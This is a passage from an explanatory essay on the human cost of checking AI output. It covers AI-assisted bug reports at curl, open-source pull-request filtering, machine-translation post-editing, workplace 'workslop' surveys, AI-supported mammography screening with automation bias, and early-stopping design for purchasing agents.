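The reports changed after that. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now used AI to some degree. Reports were also arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026 that very few reporters helped fix what they found. In a later post, Stenberg complained that reports had grown to hundreds of lines and were often repetitive.

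Ending payments may have driven away people hoping for easy money, but it can't explain the whole change. More than 20 other open-source projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they too were getting more reports of decent quality. Better AI tools are a likely reason, and they became available at about the time curl stopped paying.

The security team still had too much to do, because credible reports take real work to handle. In June 2026, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would accept no vulnerability reports by any route from July 1 to August 3. He later wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team had feared an avalanche of reports when it reopened, but only seven came in the first week, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of August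 8, 2026.

Curl still had flaws despite the quiet. Stenberg (2026) reported in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that by the fall, the team had 22 vulnerabilities to fix in a release planned for October 14, which it had moved up because one of them was serious. Filtering out every AI-written report would probably have excluded some of the most useful ones.

### What each remedy costs honest contributors

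Raskin and colleagues note that GitHub now lets projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. A limit stops someone from flooding a project, but the 1,786 slop pull requests they found came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had sent only one of them. Even a lifetime limit of one per account would have prevented no more than 40% of the slop. Under a limit of one open pull request, an honest contributor with several unrelated fixes has to wait for a reviewer before sending the next one. They might instead combine the fixes into one large pull request, which is harder to review.

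Disclosure rules take little effort to follow, but they depend on honesty. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects, which found that 118 had an AI policy and that about half of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use. Only 13.9% of the slop pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' study disclosed AI use from the start, though not every project required it. A person who admits to using AI may face more questions, as curl's reporters did, than one who hides it. Once nearly all reports involve AI, disclosure also stops helping reviewers tell good reports from bad ones. Disclosure can still help a reviewer decide what to check, and another study cited by Rahman and colleagues found richer review discussions in projects with explicit AI policies.

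Automatic screening can save more time, but some of the people it turns away will have done nothing wrong. In the example above, 62 of the 200 pull requests that Dao's model flagged would not have taken much effort to review. Filters based on size are hardest on someone making a large but necessary change, so Dao and colleagues suggest exceptions for work linked to a known problem. Other filters are based on the author. One bot in Raskin and colleagues' study flagged people for having new GitHub accounts, which most beginners have.

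Some projects go further and require an existing member to vouch for a newcomer. These projects may lose little code in the short term. Rahman and colleagues cite research from before AI agents in which casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular projects but wrote less than 2% of the changes. But a project that keeps out casual contributors may later struggle to find new maintainers. Newcomers may already be having a harder time. Another study they cite estimates that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. This may be because their submissions got worse or because reviewers became less willing to give strangers a chance.

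Closing submissions protects maintainers completely while it lasts, but it harms people outside the project. Someone who found a flaw in curl on July 1 had to wait more than a month to report it, and in the meantime users remained exposed to any attacker who also found it. Ending the bounty also cost skilled researchers an average of about $1,100 for each genuine flaw, and some may now look for flaws in projects that still pay bounties.

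Projects can instead ask for evidence before review. Some now reject a pull request if it doesn't include a screenshot or other proof that the author tested the change. This takes an honest contributor a few minutes and gives the reviewer some of what Rahman's respondents said they wanted. Agents can produce test results too, so the evidence helps only if it is quicker to check than the code. Stenberg explains that curl now makes more reports public early so that outsiders can help assess them, but this may also reveal a real flaw to attackers before the fix is ready.

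## Correcting machine translations and AI-written office documents

Code reviewers can ask for proof that a change passed its tests before they read it, but no test can show that a translated leaflet or an AI-written market report is right. Someone has to read it and correct the errors, which translators call post-editing. This isn't always necessary, because a reader who only wants the gist of a text can accept errors that a publisher can't, as O'Brien explains in *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (2022).

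Researchers have been timing translators and counting their edits since at least the early 1990s. Much of the evidence on office documents comes from surveys in which people estimate how long they spend fixing AI output. Companies that sell software or training to employers ran the best-known surveys.

### Three kinds of effort

Translation researchers still use Hans Krings's distinction between three kinds of effort in post-editing. It comes from his German thesis, which dates from 1994 according to Jakobsen's review of the English version. Temporal effort is the time a correction takes. Technical effort is the physical work of making it, which researchers count in keystrokes or edits. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to spot a fault and decide how to fix it. Researchers can't observe thinking directly, so they infer it from pauses in typing, how long the eyes rest on a word, or rating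 scales like those in the interruption experiments.

The time, thought and typing that editing takes don't always increase together. Suppose a translator doubts a drug name in a patient leaflet, spends four minutes looking it up and finds that the machine had it right. She has put in a good deal of thought without typing a correction. In the next sentence she retypes a clumsy clause, which takes 80 keystrokes and hardly any thought.

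### The edit rate

The usual measure of technical effort is the edit rate:

edit rate = edits needed to make the text acceptable / number of words in the acceptable text

If a 30-word sentence needs 6 edits, its edit rate is 6/30, or 20%. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a whole phrase any distance.

*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) introduced this version because comparing a machine's text with an existing human translation penalized good wording. In one example, the machine wrote "the Saudis" where the human translator had "Saudi Arabia", and it put "this week" at the start of the sentence instead of after the verb. Matching the human version takes four edits in 13 words, or 31%. But the machine's only real fault was leaving out "American", which takes one edit to fix, or 8%.

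Snover and colleagues tried both methods on 100 sentences that two systems had translated from Arabic. The average edit rate was 49.6% when they compared each sentence with the closest of four existing translations, and 33.5% when people corrected the machine's wording. To calculate the rate, they divided the number of edits by the average length of the existing translations, so that annotators couldn't lower it by favoring longer wordings.

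The edit rate is the smallest number of changes that would turn one text into the other, so it leaves out words that the translator deleted and then typed again. It also gives every edit the same weight. In a 30-word sentence, restoring a missing "not" in a warning about a medicine adds about 3%, the same as correcting a capital letter.

How much a translation gets edited also depends on who edits it. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translation systems on specialized texts and found that translators had an average edit rate of 8.0%, while experts in language technology averaged over 10 points more. In a 30-word sentence, that means two or three edits compared with more than five. The paper suggests that translators are used to following post-editing guidelines, while the other group may see the job differently. A low edit rate can therefore mean that the translation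 was good, that the editor was restrained or that the editor missed something.

### Why a small correction can take a long time

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) recorded every keystroke while 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Each translator worked through about 8,700 words of medical abstracts and social media posts. For 18 of the 24, the software highlighted words that might be wrong.

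The researchers compared how fast each of these 18 translators worked with highlights and on a later set of texts without them. On medical abstracts, two-thirds were slower with highlights, and some took up to twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, and some worked up to three times as fast.

Sarti and colleagues think the kind of error explains the difference. A highlighted medical term can lead a translator to check terminology, even if the correction is a single word. Faults in the social media posts were more often matters of style, which a translator can fix immediately. An edit count would barely distinguish the two. The comparison is imperfect because translators worked on the texts without highlights last, and those texts were different, though on related subjects.

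Differences between translators affected editing time more than the highlights did. Translators who were fast in a trial session stayed fast throughout. A statistical model of editing times explained 93% of the variation when it accounted for the translator and the sentence, but only 41% when it ignored both.

It is hard to compare language models with older translation systems unless the same people correct both. *APEX-VW* (2026), a collection of health care texts translated from English into Spanish, includes output from OpenAI and from three translation services. One linguist corrected all the texts from DeepL and ModernMT, and another corrected all those from Language Weaver and OpenAI. If OpenAI's texts took less time to correct than DeepL's, the reason could be the system, the linguist or the texts. *APEX-VW* kept each document with one system and one linguist so that researchers could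 follow a mistake from its first appearance through the rest of the document.

Neither design can show how much time machine translation saves, because nobody translated from scratch. Sarti and colleagues cite earlier research in which post-editing made translators more productive without lowering quality. Their own study used NLLB, a translation-only system, and general-purpose language models may make different errors.

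Language models can also do some of the correcting. *CHORUS* (2026), which presents a set of AI agents for professional translators, cites studies in which language models edited machine translations and improved their quality scores. It also cites evidence that small changes to the examples in a model's instructions can make its translations much worse. A translator who is responsible for the text therefore still has to check it.

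### Errors that survive correction

Snover and colleagues had other people check the corrected sentences, and they changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small grammar mistakes. The first annotators couldn't read the Arabic originals and had been coached to make as few edits as possible, so professional translators might well leave fewer mistakes.

Professionals miss serious errors too. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 in their texts, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without. Since nobody can correct more than all of the errors, the translators without highlights must have left at least about one in seven uncorrected. This figure is rough because only six people worked without highlights.

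Overall quality ratings hardly differed between the two groups. A wrong number in one sentence barely changes an average over many sentences, even if that error would do the most harm. Working faster, however, did not seem to make the corrections worse.

The traditional safeguard is a second reader, and APEX-VW used one. After the two linguists had corrected the texts to a publishable standard, a third proofread everything and made the terminology consistent. An office worker who receives a colleague's AI-written report usually has no second reader to help.

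### Workslop

Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) gave the name "workslop" to AI-written work that looks polished but doesn't help anyone get the job done. Their *Harvard Business Review* article, *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, drew on an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers. The research arm of the company BetterUp ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025.

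In the survey, 40% of people said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each incident took about two hours on average to deal with. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* converts this into a cost of $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The second figure appears to come from multiplying $186 a month by 40% of 10,000 people, which gives $8.9 million a year.

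All of this depends on people's memories, which can differ from what happened, a problem called recall error. People are more likely to remember a report that took all afternoon to fix than one that took five minutes, so the two-hour average may be too high. They may also include an incident from seven weeks ago when asked about the past month.

The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Respondents thought that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Futurism's *Worker Bee*, a later article, puts the time lost at 3.4 hours a month. At two hours per incident, that is 1.7 incidents a month. If those were 15.4% of the work people received, they would receive only about 11 pieces of work a month, which seems very few for an office job. Perhaps respondents counted every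 disappointing email when estimating the share of workslop, but only the worst cases when estimating the time lost.

Recipients also have to guess whether AI wrote a document, as maintainers do with pull requests. The published figures don't include a comparison with bad work that people wrote themselves. Office workers sent each other padded reports long before chatbots existed. If some of today's workslop comes from people who used to write equally empty memos without AI, companies already had part of the loss that the survey attributes to AI.

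BetterUp has an interest in the result because it sells leadership coaching. Its summary of the findings describes workslop as a leadership problem and then advertises its own platform as the solution. The involvement of a Stanford lab is somewhat reassuring, but the findings are still subject to recall error and the comparison is still missing.

Even taken at face value, the survey doesn't show whether companies lose time overall. Suppose AI saves the writer of a memo 50 minutes, and a workslop memo takes the recipient two hours to sort out. The company then loses time only if more than about 42% of its AI-written memos are workslop. The respondents' 15.4% is a share of all the work they receive. If AI wrote all of that work, the company would save much more time than it lost. If AI wrote only a third of it, about 46% of the AI-written work would be workslop, and the company would lose time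 overall.

### How much of the saved time people keep

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, asked 3,200 leaders and employees about the time they saved and lost by using AI. About 37% of the time saved went on rework, according to IT Brew's *AI rework is a nagging problem, even as technology booms*. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) adds that most people reported saving between one and seven hours a week, and that the rework included rewriting and checking facts. Someone who saves five hours would keep just over three after rework. These workers therefore reported a net saving, though the finding is often quoted as evidence of waste.

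Foxit, which sells document software, got a much bleaker result. Its marketing chief gives the figures in TechRadar's *The verification economy is redefining productivity*.

| Survey and group | Time saved per week | Time spent checking or correcting | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday, leaders and employees | 1 to 7 hours for most | Not given in hours | 37% |
| Foxit, executives | 4 h 36 min | 4 h 20 min | 94% |
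| Foxit, other users | 3 h 36 min | 3 h 50 min | 106% |

Some of the gap may come from the questions, since Foxit asked how long people spend validating AI output, which includes reading documents that turn out to be fine. Foxit's net figures are also very sensitive to error, because each is a small difference between two large estimates. Ordinary users' 14-minute weekly loss would disappear if they had overestimated their checking time by only about 6%, and few people know their checking time that precisely.

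These surveys also can't be combined into a total for a whole company. Workday's 37% refers to the time AI users save. If they send on a poor report without checking it, they keep all the time they saved, and a colleague spends the two hours dealing with it. *AI Debt*, a conceptual article on hidden burdens of this kind, argues for measuring whole workflows because the person who benefits from AI is often not the one who has to repair its output.

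Scott's *The Workslop Crisis*, an article since published by Workday, repeats BetterUp's figures and features BetterUp's chief scientist. The 40% and two-hour figures now appear in many places, but both come from the same 1,150 people.

### Knowing when to stop checking

Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that checking takes so much time because it is hard to know when to stop. Someone who writes a document usually knows when it is finished, or at least good enough, but someone who checks it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. They have to decide what to check and how, and finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none. Wilkins (2026) reports Feigh's explanation in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It’s Erasing Any Productivity* and links the idea of a "verification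 burden" to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems.

In another invented example, a manager receives an AI-written report that has a 30% chance of containing a serious error. Each careful reading takes her 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of catching any such error. The chance that an error remains falls to 18% after one reading that finds nothing, 10% after two and 5% after three, but it never reaches zero. The same pattern holds for an agent that searches records for an answer they may not contain.

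Suppose a report has a 30% chance of containing an error, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching it each time she reads the report, which takes 10 minutes. If a missed error would waste 200 minutes, the first reading saves 30 minutes on average (0.30 × 0.50 × 200). If she finds nothing, a second reading saves about 18 minutes and a third slightly less than 10, so she should stop after two. With a 60% starting chance of an error, she should read the report up to four times, and with a 5% chance, she shouldn't check it at all. But she doesn't know the starting chance. The calculation also assumes that each reading gives her a fresh chance of catching the error, although people tend to overlook the same thing twice.

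Translators have an advantage over a manager checking an AI-written market report, because they can compare the translation with the original sentence by sentence and are done when they reach the end. The report usually has no original. To check a sales figure, the manager may have to find out where it came from, and if the AI made it up, she could search for a long time.

Wilkins's conclusion that AI is more trouble than it is worth in the workplace goes further than Feigh's argument. Feigh explains why checking can take longer than people expect, but not how often it takes longer than doing the work by hand, which depends on the task. A manager can check a meeting invitation at a glance, and she will notice most mistakes in an AI-written summary of a document she knows well as she reads it.

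### Logged time and people's opinions

The translators' highlights address part of Feigh's problem, since they suggest where an error might be. Sarti and colleagues tested three kinds of highlights. The first came from a model trained to find translation errors, and the second from the translation system's own uncertainty. The third marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, so it was about as good as such highlights could be.

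None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, not even those based on other professionals' corrections. A highlight marks a possible error, but the translator still has to work out whether anything is wrong. Several translators said the highlights often marked correct text, which distracted them. Others said they went back to checking every sentence after seeing the highlights miss errors.

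Most translators also said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. But translators with highlights corrected more of the planted errors, and in the logs, those working into Italian changed more than twice as much text as colleagues without highlights. If professionals misjudged how a tool had affected work they had just finished, office workers who estimate a month of AI use from memory are unlikely to do better.

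*Time Is Effort* (2025) applies the translators' methods to grammar-correction tools, evaluating them by estimating how long a person would need to correct their output. A company could similarly measure the work its own reports take by having the same employees write some with AI and some without, in random order, and logging the time everyone spends on each report until it is fit to use. It would also need to plant a few errors to see whether they are caught, because a team that skipped checking would appear faster.

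## AI in breast cancer screening

Researchers in a Swedish breast cancer screening trial randomly assigned cases to reviewers with or without AI, counted the human work, and followed the patients to see what the reviewers had missed. AI reduced the reading by almost half with no measurable harm. Office work still lacks this kind of comparison. But in another experiment, when researchers deliberately made the AI's rating wrong, even very experienced radiologists chose the right rating less than half the time.

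### Two readers for every mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts. In European screening programs, two radiologists usually read each one, which is called double reading. They can send difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Germany, the two readers work independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the part of Sweden where the trial took place, the second reader can see the first one's decision.

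In double reading, the second reading finds few extra cancers for the work involved. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled estimate of 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than with a single reader, or one extra cancer for about 2,270 extra readings. Many countries are short of the breast radiologists who do this work.

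Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening. In about 20% to 30% of these cases, the earlier mammogram showed highly suspicious signs.

### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the MASAI trial's full results on cancer detection. The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and randomly assigned half to ordinary double reading and half to AI-supported reading.

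In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. A radiologist read every mammogram, whatever its score, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

Radiologists could see the score before they started reading. For scores of 8 to 10, Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images but hid the marks at first. Radiologists were instructed to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves, and to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

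The table shows the results, with interval cancer counts calculated from the rates in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
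| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. Nobody measured the time this saved, but it would be about 970 hours if radiologists read 50 mammograms an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume. Consensus meetings were about equally common in both groups, so the work didn't simply move there.

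Radiologists also detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 51%. Removing a second reader can't increase detection by itself, so the extra detections must have come from the marks, from how radiologists used the scores, or partly from chance.

An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the scores sorted the mammograms.

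| Risk score | Radiologists | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Based on these scores, the second radiologist read the mammograms in the group with 85% of the detected cancers. In that group, 13 of every 14 mammograms still showed no cancer, a higher share of false alarms than the first Epic sepsis model produced. But a second reading takes a minute or two and doesn't interrupt anyone, so a false alarm at this stage does little harm.

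### What the trial does and doesn't establish

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues found to be 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, which is within the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept. The result shows that AI-supported reading is unlikely to be much worse than double reading, but not that it prevents interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) notes that the drop wasn't significant but still considers that the results confirm a role for AI-supported reading.

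Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in that group during follow-up. If the two groups started out alike, about 65 of the extra cancers would otherwise have stayed undetected in that period. Some would have grown until the next screening, and finding them early could make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would be a mistake, but nobody could tell which patients had been treated unnecessarily.

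The types of cancer only partly settle this. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and low-grade tumors that hadn't spread into nearby tissue did not increase. But 33 of those 53 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of all known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. That measure counts every extra cancer as a success, even if it would never have harmed the woman.

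MASAI doesn't show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer, or whether the saving in radiologists' time justifies the price of the software. It tested one AI system with one make of X-ray machine, and all the reading took place at one center. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* notes that most of the radiologists were fairly experienced, so the results may not carry over to other programs.

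The trial also didn't count how often the AI misled someone. Because false alarms hadn't increased, Lång and colleagues concluded that access to its output had caused no harmful automation bias. But when a radiologist misses a cancer by trusting a low score too much, the number of false alarms doesn't rise. Interval cancers are a better test, although better detection in some women could hide misses in others. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, compared with 40 in the control group. This difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite earlier research that doesn't support the idea that AI tends to give these cancers low scores.

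### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

To measure how far an AI's mistakes mislead people, researchers have to know which of its suggestions are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore chose the suggestions themselves. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, with help from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

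AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

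When the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time, though still more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Experience made little difference to accuracy when the AI was right.

The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so these falls in accuracy combine the help from correct suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. They don't measure the harm compared with working alone. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would rate 65% of mammograms correctly without AI. On the experiment's figures, the AI would help on average if more than about 75% of its suggestions were correct. This assumes that radiologists would trust it equally at any error rate, but people who rarely see it fail may check it less. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because neighboring categories can lead to the same decision about the patient.

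A 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, suggests that experience can protect readers from AI errors better than this. Nine readers assessed 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

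The result limits Dratsch's finding more than it contradicts it. Thirty readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect on the most experienced readers. The result also concerns false marks, which a specialist can examine and dismiss, whereas a reader has no mark to examine when the AI misses a real aneurysm.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can search for as long as they like, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

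Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work, 50 of them with cancer. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't recognize the added cases. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%.

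Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to someone who was looking for them. They also raised more false alarms (27% compared with 20%), though this difference could be due to chance.

When targets are rare, people tend to give up searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they flag anything. But the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how rare the targets were. No patient's treatment depended on the laboratory session, so radiologists could flag a doubtful case without sending anyone for needless tests. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there.

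*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that many attempts to reduce the effect have failed and that it also occurs among airport security staff.

### What a filter leaves for the reader

A filter that removes cases with nothing wrong makes faults more common among the cases that remain. According to the prevalence effect, people should then catch a larger share of those faults. If the filter removes faulty cases instead, the remaining faults are rarer and people should miss a larger share of them.

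MASAI's scores split one list of mammograms into several without removing any. Radiologists found cancer in 7.2% of the mammograms that scored 10, about 12 times the average, and in 0.02% of those that scored 1 to 7. They should therefore have been more inclined to flag a doubtful finding in a mammogram that scored 10 than in one that scored 1 to 7.

Because most of the cancers were on the high-risk list, this could be a good exchange. If greater alertness helped radiologists find 10% more cancers on that list, they would find about 21 more. If they missed half of the cancers among mammograms that scored 1 to 7, they would miss about six. Lång and colleagues designed the trial partly to take advantage of this, hoping the scores would reduce misses among high-risk women and false alarms among low-risk ones. But every radiologist in the AI group could see the scores, so the trial can't show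 how much of the benefit came from seeing them.

In office work, a filter is more likely to remove the faults. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI-written reports, 100 of which contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 20 through. If the company adds a filter that first removes 90 of the faulty reports, the reviewer has 910 left to read, 10 of them faulty. Two errors would then get through at the old catch rate, or six if the reviewer now catches only 40%.

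Six is still much better than 20, so the company should keep the filter, but it shouldn't assume that the reviewer is as good a safeguard as before. The reviewer now reads about 230 reports for every error caught, up from 12 or 13.

The errors that remain may also be harder to recognize, whether or not they are rare. Anthropic's testers did even worse on the dangerous commands that the automatic check missed than on those it caught. The prevalence effect might help explain why Yan's participants, who saw far more actions worth refusing, blocked a larger share of them than the testers did, but neither study was designed to test this.

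### When AI and prevalence pull in different directions

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared how AI and a high share of cancers affected radiologists' readings of the same mammograms. The 758 mammograms came from old Swedish screening records, and half were from women who had cancer. Three radiologists read them first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with the AI's ratings and marks visible from the start.

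| Reading | Cancers recalled | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI, half with cancer | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI, half with cancer | 75% | 86% |

The study radiologists flagged far more women than the original radiologists had, probably because they gradually realized how common cancer was in the set. Using the AI then reduced the number they flagged, though not to the original level. Researchers in an earlier study had chosen its cutoff for flagging a mammogram to match the caution of an ordinary screening radiologist, and the AI missed cancers that the study radiologists had flagged without it.

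With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found earlier and found 16 they had missed earlier, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women and decided faster, in 13 seconds on average instead of 21. Nearly all of their changed decisions cleared a woman they had flagged earlier. About a third of those changes were wrong, mostly where the signs of cancer were subtle.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of automation bias. An AI can move readers toward its own level of caution, so that they miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, or the reverse. This can be useful if the screening program chooses that level well. An AI can also lead readers to accept its errors and make more mistakes of every kind, which is never useful. The study had only three readers, and they always used the AI in the second session, so practice may explain some of the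 change.

### Why the outcomes differ

An AI can sometimes mislead radiologists and still improve the overall result, so MASAI is consistent with the experiment with wrong ratings. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when the AI was wrong, and they made it wrong on 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. MASAI measured the overall result of using a real system that was usually helpful.

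The designs also differed in ways that could make mistakes more or less likely to spread. MASAI's radiologists read each mammogram before seeing any marks, so they had already formed an opinion. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists saw the suggested rating while choosing their own. Reading first may help, but it doesn't prevent all influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence in Mammography Interpretation by Radiology Residents* (2026), trainees rated mammograms and then reconsidered their ratings with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

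A screening program can avoid the problem by not showing radiologists the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI worked as an independent reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two. But both radiologists still have to read every case, and people at the meeting have to review the AI's false alarms.

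MASAI's AI also mostly directed radiologists' attention, whereas the one in Dratsch's experiment proposed an answer. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and decide it is harmless, but has to repeat the whole judgment to check a rating. The distinction isn't absolute, because a score of 2 suggests there is nothing to find and a score in the top 1% came with an instruction to recall. But radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in that top group, so they weren't following the AI automatically.

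Marking suspicious areas on mammograms doesn't guarantee a good result either. Lång and colleagues cite studies of older marking software, which increased false alarms and costs so much that its use in screening wasn't justified. The accuracy of the marks may therefore matter more than the use of marks itself.

The table separates explanations that these studies tested from those that remain conjecture.

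| Explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI output misleads readers | Readers did worse with wrong ratings and false marks | Tested |
| Experience protects readers | It helped in both experiments, but fully in only one | Tested, with mixed results |
| Readers flag more when cancer is common | Evans and colleagues and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues both found this | Tested, but clinics and study sessions differed in other ways |
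| Readers adopt the AI's level of caution | Three radiologists moved toward it | Tested on a small scale |
| Reading before seeing the marks reduces bias | All of MASAI's AI-supported readers had the same instructions | Conjecture |
| Directing attention misleads less than proposing an answer | None of these studies compared the two with the same AI | Conjecture |

Researchers could test both conjectures by showing radiologists the same AI findings as either marks or ratings, before or after the radiologists make their own judgment. The test would need to include cases where the AI is known to be wrong, because the average result alone might not show the difference.

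## Design patterns for stopping early

In breast screening, at least one radiologist reads every mammogram, whatever score the AI gives it. But an agent that buys things can spend money before anyone has checked the purchase, so its designer has to decide in advance when it should stop. Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents, in software that depended on other programs that might be slow or broken. Most of the methods below come from that work.

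For example, an office manager might ask an agent to buy 40 laptops of a particular model, with English keyboards and payment by invoice. The laptops must arrive by Friday and cost no more than 40,000 euros, including delivery. They replace rented laptops, so the agent also has to end the rental. The supplier charges 950 euros each, or 38,000 for 40. With free delivery, they would arrive the following Wednesday. With express delivery, they would arrive on Thursday, but that adds a flat 2,500 euros, for a total of 40,500. The agent can't meet both the deadline and the budget, and it should find this out before it orders anything.

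### Checking the conditions first

Shore (2004) argued in *Fail Fast* that a program should fail immediately and visibly when something goes wrong. In his example, a developer mistypes a setting for the maximum number of connections. If the program quietly uses a default of 10, everything seems fine until customers run into slowdowns that could take days to explain. If it stops with a message naming the missing setting and the file, the developer fixes the typo in 30 seconds.

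Some failures are predictable before work starts. Nygard (2018), in *Release It!, 2nd Edition*, compares finding them late to standing in a long line at a government office and learning at the counter that you filled out the wrong form. In earlier slides, *Failure Comes in Flavors*, Nygard recommends checking the input, securing critical resources early and finding out whether a required service is already down.

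For the laptops, the check is simple arithmetic, but it has to cover all the conditions together. The agent can buy 40 laptops within the budget if they arrive late, get 40 by Friday if it overspends, or meet the budget and the deadline with a smaller order. An agent that checked the conditions one at a time, or even in pairs, would find nothing wrong. The agent also needs the delivery fee, which many shops show only at checkout, so it may have to go through most of an order before it can tell that it shouldn't place the order.

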